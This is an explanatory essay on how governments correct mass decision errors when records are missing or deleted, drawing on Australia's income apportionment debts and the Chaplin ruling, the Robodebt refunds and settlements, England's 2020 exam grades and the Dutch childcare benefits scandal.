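Old records can also mislead. An official who finds a ten-year-old debt on Ana's file may treat it as a sign of dishonesty, even if the agency cancelled it long ago. Some rules therefore require organisations to delete data even when it has been useful for correction. The new EU regulation lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in an AI system, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. Anyone who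 later wants to check whether the correction worked may have to collect the data again.

The harm from deleting records is easier to overlook than the harm from a data breach. People are usually notified of a breach, and the press may report it, but the family of an underpaid pensioner may never learn that there was money to claim. This isn't a reason to keep every record, but an agency that considers only the risk of a breach will tend to choose a retention period that is too short.

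### Keeping less for longer

One compromise is to put old records in sealed storage. The agency encrypts them, removes them from the systems that officials use every day and allows access only for correcting errors or deciding legal claims. It could require two keys and give one to an ombudsman, so that neither the agency nor the ombudsman could open the records alone. The GDPR already allows something similar on a small scale, since people who need their data for a legal claim can ask an organisation to store it without otherwise using it. Sealing makes casual misuse harder and stolen files less useful, but the agency still has to protect the keys, and losing one would in effect delete the records.

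An agency can also keep its rules longer than the personal data it holds. Old program versions, settings and test results usually contain little or no information about individuals, so there is less reason to delete them. With a payslip and the rule from the right year, the agency could still recompute Ana's award, but it could not use the rules to find her underpaid colleague, who never complained.

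The agency could keep a short index of its decisions after deleting the full records, so that it could still find people like the colleague. Each entry would contain the case number, rule version, payroll file identifier, result and date. The agency would keep names and addresses in a separate sealed list. If a payroll file later proved faulty, the agency could write to everyone whose income figure came from it and ask for their payslips. The index would still be personal data, because the agency could link it to names, but someone who stole only the index would learn much less than from the full records.

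The agency can also stop deletion as soon as it suspects an error. Australia's National Archives can freeze the disposal of records across government, for instance when a royal commission begins. The EU regulation lets the Commission's AI Office order an operator to keep data and documents, but only for the systems it supervises, such as AI on very large online platforms. These measures allow other records to be deleted as usual, but they cannot restore records already deleted.

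A delay of a few months in pausing deletion can matter. DWP began looking into possible errors in April 2020 but did not pause deletion until January 2021. If it followed its normal schedule in between, it deleted records of people who had died between about April 2016 and January 2017. At LCP's figure of roughly 500,000 deaths a year among people over pension age, that could be up to 375,000 records. Most of those people had probably received the right pension, and the department would have kept the records of some whose spouses were still alive. A pause in April would have been a small burden, and the department could have resumed deletion if the suspicion had proved wrong.

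## Correcting millions of Australian welfare debts with missing records

Britain's pensions department deleted some of the records it later needed. In Australia, a much larger group of welfare debts depends on facts that, in many cases, nobody ever recorded. For about three decades, the government calculated these debts using income apportionment, a method that could assign a person's wages to the wrong fortnight. This was an official calculation practice, not AI, although *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) dates its use in the department's software to 2003. The case is the closest to a measured test of correction without full records, because the agency tried to recalculate a sample of old debts.

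### How income apportionment worked

Services Australia pays many benefits fortnightly and reduces them as income rises. Until December 2020, the law required it to count wages in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" them. Many payslips gave only a total, and a pay week could begin in one benefit fortnight and end in the next. According to the Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment*, the agency divided the total evenly among the days the payslip covered. The law allowed this when those days fell within a single benefit fortnight, but generally not when they spanned two.

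Spreading wages can raise or lower a person's benefits. Suppose a benefit pays up to $300 a fortnight, ignores the first $100 of income and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that. Mia and Tom each do all their work in the first of two fortnights, but the agency spreads their wages evenly over both:

| | Wages | Correct payments | Payments after spreading | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | $400 | $150 + $300 = $450 | $250 + $250 = $500 | $50 too much |
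| Tom | $1,000 | $0 + $300 = $300 | $100 + $100 = $200 | $100 too little |

If the agency had originally paid Tom the correct $300, a later review would find a debt of $100 that he did not owe.

*Miscalculation*, Klapdor's paper for Australia's Parliamentary Library, gives the example of a casual worker on JobSeeker, the unemployment benefit, under the rules of March 2020. The worker should have received $526.50 over two fortnights. Apportionment gives $463.80, so a review would have produced a false debt of $62.70. Unlike Robodebt, apportionment generally used actual payslips.

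The gap in the payslips therefore helped cause the error and made it hard to correct. It was not the only cause, because the department had also misunderstood the law. Rudge and O'Donovan note that the Ombudsman found officials sometimes spread wages even when they had evidence of when people had earned them. Klapdor reports that officials have not been able to establish when or why the practice began.

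### The Ombudsman's two investigations

A Senate committee questioned the practice in October 2020. An unrelated reform of income reporting ended it that December, but the old debts remained. In 2021, Services Australia stopped raising debts for the earlier period and paused many reviews. It did not pause the recovery of existing debts until October 2023.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman heard about the problem in February 2023 and opened two investigations. The first found that the agency had apportioned income unlawfully from about 2003, and possibly earlier. It did not settle how to recalculate the debts. The Ombudsman recommended asking the Solicitor-General for an opinion, but the Solicitor-General declined to give one until the agencies' own lawyers had tried to agree.

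The second investigation looked at what the agencies had done for the people affected. *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023) reported that the agencies still could not say how many people were affected or how much payments had gone up or down. The Ombudsman accepted that missing payroll records might make the effect impossible to calculate in many cases, but not that this excused so little sampling and planning. The report recommended a statistically significant sample and asked the agencies to consider a large-scale waiver. Because a waiver alone would not help people who had already repaid their debts or had been underpaid, Anderson wanted the agencies to tell them about other remedies.

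At that point the agencies had identified about 108,000 reviews, requests for explanations and possible debts. When the department later included repaid debts, it counted about 5.5 million debts that might be affected. About 3 million people had held these debts, which were worth $4.4 billion. The debts were 19 years old on average, the median debt was $330, and people had fully repaid 97 per cent of them. The department could tell which debts involved apportionment only by opening each file. The count leaves out people who have died, and the debt system goes back only to 1993.

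### Matthew Chaplin's missing dates

A dispute over less than $1,000 settled what the law required when nobody could tell which fortnight a person's wages belonged to. The agency needed this answer to recalculate debts.

Matthew Chaplin worked casually at a grocery store in 2014 and 2015 while receiving youth allowance. He mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. Information from the tax office revealed this in 2019, and the government demanded $911.98. His payslips showed the hours he worked each week but not which days he worked, and his employer had not kept a record of the days either.

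The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) illustrates the problem with one week's wages. Chaplin earned $473.55 between Monday 4 August and Sunday 10 August 2014, and the store paid him on 14 August. One benefit fortnight ended on Wednesday 6 August and the next began the following day. The possible treatments give very different results:

| Treatment | Income in the fortnight ending 6 August | Income in the fortnight starting 7 August |
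|---|---|---|
| Apportionment, at $67.65 a day | $202.95 | $270.60 |
| Chaplin's argument: ignore income with no known earning date | $0 | $0 |
| The department's argument: count it when he received it | $0 | $473.55 |

A majority of the Full Federal Court accepted the department's result in July 2025. Justice Kennett dissented, arguing that the law gives a single correct answer for each fortnight, which cannot change because documents disappear. In his view, if the government could not show when Chaplin had earned the money, it could not be satisfied that he owed the debt. He also pointed out that the department's approach would fail if nobody knew the date of payment either.

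In June 2026, the High Court unanimously ruled for the department. It read the law as instructions to an official working with the available evidence. Under those instructions, income "is to be taken into account", so the official cannot ignore wages merely because the earning date is unknown. The official must use the earliest fortnight in which the evidence shows the person had earned or received the money.

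The government could therefore recompute Chaplin's debt, at $806.16, without establishing when he had worked. That figure is legally correct, but it may differ from what he would have owed if his payslips had shown which days he worked, because the law would then have required the government to use those days.

Before the High Court ruled, Rudge and O'Donovan objected to making benefit recipients bear the consequences of missing evidence. The Federal Court majority had relied partly on a principle from a 1722 case in which a goldsmith refused to return a jewel to a chimney sweep's boy. The goldsmith's wrongdoing had made the jewel's value hard to prove, so the court gave the boy the benefit of the doubt. Rudge and O'Donovan argue that the majority reversed this principle. Chaplin reported the wrong income, but he did not cause the dates to be missing, and the government had not used its powers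 to demand them at the time. Employers must keep the relevant records for five to seven years, but Parliament removed a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts in 2016.

### What the sample found

Services Australia examined 970 debts based on employment income and recalculated as many as it could, using the method that the courts upheld in Chaplin's case:

| Result | Debts |
|---|---|
| Examined | 970 |
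| Affected by apportionment | 614 |
| Affected, with enough information to recalculate | 409 |
| Fell after recalculation | 272 |
| Rose | 126 |
| Did not change | 11 |

The agency could recalculate two thirds of the affected debts. The median change was less than $100. In total, the debts that fell lost 20 per cent of their value, and those that rose gained 19 per cent.

For some people the error was much more serious. Of the 272 debts that fell, 29 fell to zero or below, so the person had owed nothing or the agency owed them money. Those 29 were 7 per cent of all the recalculated debts. If the same share held across all the affected debts, roughly 250,000 debts would disappear, belonging to somewhat fewer people because some had more than one.

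Services Australia's files lacked enough information to recalculate the remaining 205 affected debts. Records held elsewhere might make this possible, since a bank statement might show when a person received their wages, but the agency did not contact employers or banks for the exercise. The sample covers only payments after 2003. Older files may well be less complete, so two thirds could be too high an estimate for the whole group.

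Klapdor writes that the agency could recalculate only a small proportion of the affected cases, which seems inconsistent with 409 out of 614. Neither source explains the difference. Klapdor cites two earlier releases of sampling documents, and one of these rounds ran from November 2023 to February 2024, according to Rudge and O'Donovan. The figures may come from different rounds, or Klapdor may have compared the recalculated cases with a larger total. The rounds may also have used different methods. If an early round required evidence of the days people had worked, it would have had far fewer usable files than one that accepted the date of payment.

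### The cost of recalculating everything

According to Services Australia, a simple recalculation takes an average of 7.5 hours and a complex one 30 hours. With time to wait for replies, the whole process can take about two months. Multiplying these hours by the number of debts, and assuming that one employee works 1,700 hours a year, gives a rough idea of the total:

| Debts recalculated | At 7.5 hours each | At 30 hours each |
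|---|---|---|
| All 5.5 million | 41 million hours, or 24,000 years of one employee's work | 165 million hours, or 97,000 years |
| The 3.5 million probably affected | 26 million hours, or 15,000 years | 104 million hours, or 61,000 years |
| The 148,000 with recovery paused | 1.1 million hours, or 650 years | 4.4 million hours, or 2,600 years |

The middle row applies the sample's 63.3 per cent to all 5.5 million debts. It leaves out the time needed to open the other files and find that they are unaffected. The true total depends on the mix of simple and complex debts, which the department does not give.

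The department values an hour of an employer's staff time at $85.17. At the same rate for its own staff, even a simple recalculation would cost about $640 and would typically change the debt by less than $100. Recalculating all the affected debts would cost between $2.2 billion and $8.9 billion, while the debts that might be affected total $4.4 billion.

Employers and banks would have to help as well. The department expected to send them about 2.6 million requests, and estimated that the exercise would cost individuals and organisations $1.4 billion in time over ten years. At the end of the process, some people would learn that they should have repaid more.

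### The government's options

The department compared six options. Senior officials rated the fairness and timeliness of each for six groups, on a scale from −3 to +3, then averaged the two ratings and added up the groups:

| Option | What happens to the debts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Old debts stand, and paused ones stay paused | −3 |
| Waive every debt that might be affected | The government cancels or refunds them all | −1 |
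| Recalculate every affected debt | Each one falls, rises or stays the same | −8 |
| Validate apportionment by law | The debts stand | 1 |
| Validate it and partly waive paused debts | People with paused debts get up to $200 off | 1 |
| Validate it and pay compensation | The debts stand, but people can apply for a payment | 2 |

The scores depend heavily on how the officials set up the comparison. Employers and banks count as much as the people with affected debts, and accuracy is not a separate criterion. Some options also differ only slightly. Before rounding, the waiver scores −0.5 and the compensation scheme 1.5. For people with affected debts, officials rated the waiver fairer than the scheme (+3 against +2), but marked it down because 5.5 million refunds would take years.

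Their main objections to a waiver were about money and fairness. People had already repaid about $4 billion. In the sample, 37 per cent of the debts were unaffected by apportionment, and more than 90 per cent of the recalculated debts still left people owing money. Refunding all the debts would also seem unfair to people who had to repay other welfare debts.

The government chose validation with compensation. Parliament passed the law in November 2025, while Chaplin's appeal was pending, and it took effect on 5 December. It retrospectively makes lawful both apportionment and the method of counting income when a person receives it. A debt that was wrong only because of apportionment is now valid, and its amount is unchanged. Under the department's proposal, validation did not cover other mistakes, such as an incorrect income figure.

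### Payments of up to $600

The scheme pays people according to the size of the original debt, including any part they have already repaid. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* lists these amounts:

| Original debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Less than $200 | The full amount of the debt |
| $200 to $1,999 | $200 |
| $2,000 to $4,999 | $400 |
| $5,000 or more | $600 |

People can apply from 30 January 2026 to 29 January 2027 and may receive a payment for each eligible debt. The Department of Social Services may extend the deadline by a year in some cases, according to its *4.5.3 Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*. A payment does not cancel the debt, and anyone who accepts one gives up legal claims over the use of apportionment in that debt.

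The department based the amounts on the sample and set them slightly in people's favour. This spares officials from recalculating each debt, but it gives the same payment to people whose losses were very different. Suppose three people have each repaid a debt of $800:

| Debt after recalculation | Effect of apportionment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $640 | Lost $160 | $200 |
| $952 | Gained $152 | $200 |
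| $0 | Lost $800 | $200 |

The first two gain from the scheme. The third is $600 short, and a person who repaid $10,000 without owing anything would be $9,400 short. Rudge and O'Donovan consider the payments inadequate for most debts because the payments are capped and reflect average losses. The department replies that large debts were more likely to rise or to fall only slightly when it recalculated them. That supports the amounts as averages, but they would still not cover an unusually large loss.

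The scheme also relies on people to apply, and the department thought that most people with affected debts probably did not know about the problem. It expected about 900,000 people to apply, for 1.6 million debts, but called take-up highly uncertain. By early September 2026, Services Australia had begun to send out decisions. Its page on the scheme does not give the number of applications or payments, so it is too early to say how many people the scheme has reached.

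Some people cannot benefit from the scheme. It covers debts for periods from 20 September 2003, although apportionment goes back to at least the early 1990s. It does not compensate people who were underpaid because of apportionment but had no debt. It also excludes debts that led to a fraud conviction. Rudge and O'Donovan report that prosecutors identified 159 people prosecuted between May 2018 and May 2023 whose debts were affected, and argue that a lower debt might have led to a lighter sentence or no charge. Services Australia replies that apportionment may change the size of a debt but not a person's intent to commit fraud, and that people can still appeal.

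Welfare groups had asked for more. The Australian Council of Social Service wanted the government to waive all affected debts, and Economic Justice Australia wanted it to waive those still outstanding. Dino (2026) reports in *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* that Legal Aid NSW repeated its support for a six-year limit on debt recovery after the High Court's ruling. A limit would spare people from having to find very old payslips, but it would not refund debts they had already repaid.

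### What the missing records prevented

Services Australia could reconstruct the original decisions well enough to tell, for all 970 debts in the sample, whether somebody had apportioned the income. It lacked the correct inputs, like the income on Ana's payslip. The case is therefore better evidence about correcting decisions without the right inputs than about correcting decisions that nobody can explain.

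The debt system did not record how each debt was calculated, and that single missing field may have been the most expensive gap. Without it, the agency could not search for the affected debts and would have had to open 5.5 million files, about 2 million of which probably had nothing to do with apportionment.

If the sample is representative, the agency would have needed more evidence for about 1.2 million debts because income records were missing, but it could have recalculated about 2.3 million from its own files. Cost kept it from doing so. Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to Waive 1.2 Million Welfare Debts* reports that the validating law was meant to avoid the significant expense of recalculating potentially millions of debts.

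The 148,000 debts with recovery paused were a more manageable group. They averaged $7,880, almost ten times the average for all the debts that might be affected, so an error in one of them could matter much more. The government could have recalculated the paused debts and used fixed payments for the rest. It chose to validate the paused debts too, a decision based more on policy and money than on missing evidence.

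A waiver would not have required evidence of when people earned their wages, but the government would have needed current addresses and bank details. The department estimated that 1.56 million people who no longer received benefits would have to supply these details. The government could have cancelled the outstanding debts without them, since most of those people would have just stopped paying.

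## Correcting decisions without reconstructing them

A waiver of the apportionment debts would have spared the Australian government from recalculating them one by one. Institutions have several remedies that avoid reworking the original decisions, and these need different information. Suppose Ana's agency has lost every trace of how the payroll file came to be loaded twice:

| Remedy | What the agency must know | In Ana's case |
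|---|---|---|
| Cancel the decision | Which decisions are affected | Withdraw the debt of 400 and the penalty of 40 |
| Substitute another result | Another basis for deciding that covers everyone affected | Use the income figure that the tax office holds |
| Decide afresh | The person's current circumstances | Award 400 a month from now on if her latest payslip shows 1,200 |
| Make a flat payment | Who is eligible | Pay 300 to every claimant who worked for her employer that month |
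| Compensate exactly | The full history of the case | Pay the missing months with interest, and any loss that followed, such as a fee for late rent |

Even exact compensation depends more on what happened to Ana after the refusal than on how the software reached that decision. Institutions often combine these remedies, as Australia did after Robodebt.

### How Robodebt produced debts

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with the annual income in the tax office's records. If the two differed, the agency now called Services Australia asked the person to explain. If the person did not, or sent incomplete evidence, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period and issued a demand for the apparent overpayment.

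The simplified benefit from Mia and Tom's case pays up to $300 a fortnight, ignores the first $100 of income and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that. Priya earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives $300 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to only $100 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of $200 in each of the 13 fortnights and issues a demand for $2,600, although she owes nothing.

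Before 2015, officials used averaging only as a last resort. They investigated about 20,000 high-risk cases a year and could demand payslips from employers. Robodebt left most of that work to the person accused. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment approving the first settlement for people affected by the scheme, Murphy (2021) notes that many had great difficulty finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier. By May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for debts in about 29 cases, but the government did not appeal those decisions or stop using averaging.

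### Cancelling half a million debts

The government conceded in a test case in November 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. In May 2020 it announced refunds of everything people had repaid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and it later reduced the unpaid debts to zero. Legally, the agency set each decision aside and replaced it with a decision that there was no debt. To do this, it needed to know only whether averaging had been used, not what the person had earned.

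The agency's computer system did not record even that. *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on the refunds, describes how staff had to examine the debts by hand. They started with the debts most likely to involve averaging, where at least 90 per cent of the recorded earnings were identical from one fortnight to the next. Identical figures had also revealed averaging in Khadija Cole's notice from Michigan. Staff then compared each person's file with the tax data and looked for notes on how a colleague had calculated the debt.

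This took about six months. The agency found 525,648 averaged debts, roughly 70 per cent of all those raised under the scheme. It found more than 97,000 of them only after it widened the search in February 2020. Some files did not contain enough information to show conclusively how the agency had calculated the debt. The agency estimated in June 2020 that it might have missed between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts, about 1 per cent at most, but Manthorpe could not tell how it had reached this estimate. Staff also did not have to record why they had classified a debt as averaged or not, which made these decisions harder to review.

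Meanwhile, the agency kept collecting each debt until someone classified it. It told Manthorpe that it could not freeze all the Robodebt debts at once, because its system divided each person's repayments among all their debts. Manthorpe thought the agency should have paused them all and resumed collecting the valid ones later.

Recalculating the debts would have taken much longer than refunding them. *Supplementary submission by the Commonwealth Ombudsman* (Manthorpe, 2020) describes a person who knew that their debt was based on averaged income and waited while the agency asked former employers for income records. The agency then refunded the whole debt under the general policy.

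Cancellation probably released some people who did owe money, and it left out averaged debts from before the scheme. In its defence to the class action, the government argued that several of the people suing it had been overpaid, but the case settled before a court could test this. A leaked briefing, described in a Guardian report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, told ministers that people with averaged debts from before 2015 would be too difficult to identify. Manthorpe recommended that the agency check such a debt whenever someone asked for a review and cancel any part based on averaging alone, but this helps only people who suspect that the agency averaged their income.

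### The two Robodebt settlements

Refunds did not compensate people for the years they had gone without their money. Starting in 2015, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In November 2020, on the first day of the trial, it agreed to pay $112 million on top of the refunds.

Each person's share of the settlement depended on how much money the government had taken and how long it had kept it. Calculating the shares required records of payments and refunds, but not of anyone's true income. It also required another round of manual checks, because the legal categories did not match the agency's files. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action received nothing, mostly because the agency had based their final debts on payslips or other information that these people had supplied.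 Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He thought officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

That evidence appeared later, when the royal commission on Robodebt, which sat from 2022 to 2023, published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action used them in 2024 to seek an appeal, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a further settlement in 2025 without admitting liability. Beach (2026) approved it in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government will pay up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation.

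Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment:

| | Amount | What the claimant must show | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment, if the government took money that the person did not owe | $1,750 | Nothing further | February 2027 |
| Fixed payment, if it took nothing, or no more than a recalculated debt | $1,000 | That the averaged debt caused some loss | February 2027 |
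| Individual assessment | Depends on the loss, with limits of $20,000 for distress and similar harm and $50,000 for psychiatric illness | The loss and its cause, with medical evidence for illness | July 2028 |

If a debt contributed to someone's death, people close to that person can also claim, but only through an individual assessment and only if they have suffered a psychiatric illness as a result. Running the scheme may cost up to $60 million, or about $480 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants.

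Some of the compensation must also go to the company that financed the appeal. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, the company planned to ask for $71.25 million. Beach allowed $35 million, and the company has challenged that payout, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026). The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

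### England's exam grades in 2020

England corrected its exam grades in four days because it already had a replacement for each one. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Schools instead sent the exams regulator, Ofqual, a grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject.

Ofqual expected the schools' grades to be too high, so it used a statistical model to adjust them. For larger classes, the model did not use the teachers' grades. It predicted how many pupils should get each grade from the school's past results and the class's earlier exam performance, then assigned those grades in order of rank. If teachers proposed an A for eight pupils in a class of 20 but the model predicted four, the four highest-ranked pupils got an A and the other four got a lower grade, however good their work was.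 Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because the model had too little data, which helped the private schools that had many such classes.

The results came out on 13 August. *The Reversal Gap* (Zinner, 2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent were lower than the schools' grades, and that large groups of pupils at state schools were affected most. The appeals process could not have dealt with several hundred thousand results before universities filled their places. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave every pupil the school's grade, or the model's if that was higher.

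Better records of the model would not have helped, because Ofqual already had the inputs and the rule and could presumably have reproduced every grade. People objected to the rule itself, which lowered pupils' grades because of how earlier pupils at their school had done. It was also impossible to work out the right grades, since nobody had sat the exams. The schools' grades were useful because they existed for every pupil and did not depend on the model.

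The teachers' grades were also generous, more so in some subjects than in others. In 2019, about 25 per cent of A-level entries had received an A or A*. The model would have raised that share to about 28 per cent, and the switch to teachers' grades raised it to about 38 per cent. Giving each pupil the higher of the two grades added to the rise, because it corrected grades that were too low but not grades that were too high. A pupil with a cautious teacher could still end up with a lower grade than an equally good pupil with an optimistic one. People who had taken their exams in 2019 also had to compete with a year group that had much better grades.

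### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had no substitute decisions to use, and its tax authority's files were in poor condition. The authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. For years, it demanded the whole year's benefit back if a parent could not prove a small part of the costs. A parent who had received €9,000 and could not document €300 of her own contribution might have to repay all of the benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

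Software helped choose whom to investigate. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the tax authority's risk model had used Dutch citizenship as one of its factors, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. But officials made many of the damaging decisions themselves, often treating a whole group of parents as suspected fraudsters because they used the same childcare agency.

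Parents who wanted to know what they had done wrong had trouble finding out. Some files were incomplete, and in 2019 some parents who asked for theirs received pages of blacked-out text. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, found that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed these parents.

Days later, the government promised €30,000 to every parent it had wronged, regardless of how much the parent had lost. It also cancelled debts these parents owed to public bodies and took over many of their private ones. Their children later became entitled to between €2,000 and €10,000, depending only on age. Officials used a short initial check to establish that a parent qualified for the €30,000, and did not need to work out the right benefit for each year.

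Parents with larger losses could ask for more, but this process was much slower. A caseworker first had to assemble the file and review the parent's benefits year by year. Parents could then take claims for further losses, such as the loss of a home or job, to a separate committee on actual damage. Many waited years, and this work was still unfinished in 2025. For these families, the flat payment had only postponed the difficult questions.

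A large flat sum also makes eligibility more important. A parent just inside the boundary receives €30,000 and one just outside it receives nothing, so the parent and the state both have a strong reason to dispute a borderline case. Tens of thousands of people applied, and many turned out not to qualify. Settling those disputes still requires evidence of what the tax authority did.

### What a flat payment loses

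The total cost of a scheme can hide these differences between people. Suppose an agency knows that three people lost $1,800 between them but not how much each one lost, and pays each of them $600:

| Loss | Payment | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $600 | $600 too much |
| $300 | $600 | $300 too much |
| $1,500 | $600 | $900 too little |
| Total: $1,800 | Total: $1,800 | $0 |

Payments set without reconstructing each decision can add up to exactly what the agency owes and still give every person the wrong amount. The Australian payments of up to $600 for apportionment have this weakness. Horizon's fixed payments partly avoid it because subpostmasters can ask for an individual assessment instead.

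An agency can also treat the flat payment as a minimum and assess only the people who claim more, as the Netherlands does. In the example, it would pay $600, $600 and $1,500, a total of $2,700, plus the cost of one assessment. Assessing everyone would cost $1,800 plus three assessments. This approach is therefore cheaper than assessing everyone if an assessment costs more than $450. Even a simple recalculation of an apportionment debt would have cost more than that.

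This assumes that the person who lost $1,500 knows it and can prove it. If she cannot, she keeps the $600 and the agency saves $900 because of her missing records.

### Is reconstruction necessary?

Institutions can correct some automated decisions without reconstructing them, as happened with Robodebt and the exam grades. Australia cancelled debts without finding out what people had earned, and England replaced grades without examining how the model had treated any particular pupil.

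Reaching an accurate result for each person also does not always require reconstructing the original decision. The right outcome depends on the true facts and the right rule, not on the old reasoning. Ana's true income entitles her to 400 a month, and it still would if the agency had refused her because of a typing error or an official's grudge. For the same reason, Humboldt County could recount its missing ballots even if no one understood the software.

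An agency that demands money normally has to show that the person owes it. If it can't, "no debt" is the right legal result, even though the person may in fact have been overpaid. The law can also deal with missing evidence differently, as in Matthew Chaplin's case, where the courts let the government use the date of payment. Someone who thinks reconstruction is necessary could object that cancelling a debt is not really correcting it, because the agency has stopped asking whether the person owed money. On this view, the agency accepts a less accurate result because an accurate one costs too much, and that is a fair description of part of what happened after Robodebt.

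For benefits, missing evidence usually hurts the claimant, because cancelling a refusal does not by itself get anyone paid. Ana can produce a payslip, but other people may have lost theirs, moved abroad or died. Robodebt did much of its damage by telling people to find old payslips, and a correction exercise that begins with the same request is likely to fail many of the same people. An agency with good records can pay people without asking them for evidence.

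In some cases, the complaint is partly about the original reasoning. A Dutch parent who suspects that officials investigated her because of her nationality can receive €30,000 without learning whether they did. The reasoning can also affect the amount of compensation. Under the second Robodebt settlement, a claimant can receive additional damages if particular features of how the government pursued the debt made the harm worse, and proving that requires evidence of what the government did.

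Records matter most when an institution has to correct many decisions at once. Ana's payslip shows what she is owed, but the agency can't use it to find her underpaid colleague. Without a record of where each income figure came from, the agency would have to ask every claimant for a payslip. Robodebt's records lacked a field for the method of calculation, so staff had to do six months of manual work, during which the agency continued to collect unlawful debts. The agency had the same gap in its records when it later worked on apportionment. A document on the freedom of information website Right to Know reports that staff needed paper files for 337 cases in a sampling exercise. The files took 12 weeks to arrive, and the archive had none for 20 of the cases.

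The agency also has to measure the difference between the wrong result and the right one. If it knows that Ana should have received 400 a month but not what it paid her, it can't tell how much it still owes. Bank statements can supply the missing amount for one person, but the first Robodebt settlement required the dates and amounts of repayments by 381,000 people.

To prevent an error from recurring, the agency has to find its cause. If it calculates Ana's payment from her payslip but does not fix the import program, the program may double her recorded income again next month. But the agency does not have to reconstruct every decision to find the fault, because one well-documented case may be enough to reveal an error that affected thousands.

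The most important evidence about the cause of Robodebt was outside individual benefit files. Beach quotes the royal commission's finding that government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said the method of assessing income would not change. A perfect record of Priya's debt would have shown how the software calculated $2,600, but not how an unlawful method had been approved.

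Someone who accepts all this could still object to storing the full history of every decision, since a short list of fields would cover most of it: the method, the source of each figure, the amounts paid or collected, and the dates. But it is hard to choose the fields in advance. Manthorpe accepted that a marker for averaged debts might not have seemed necessary before Robodebt, but he thought the agency had good reason to add one once the scheme was under way and people were complaining about averaging.
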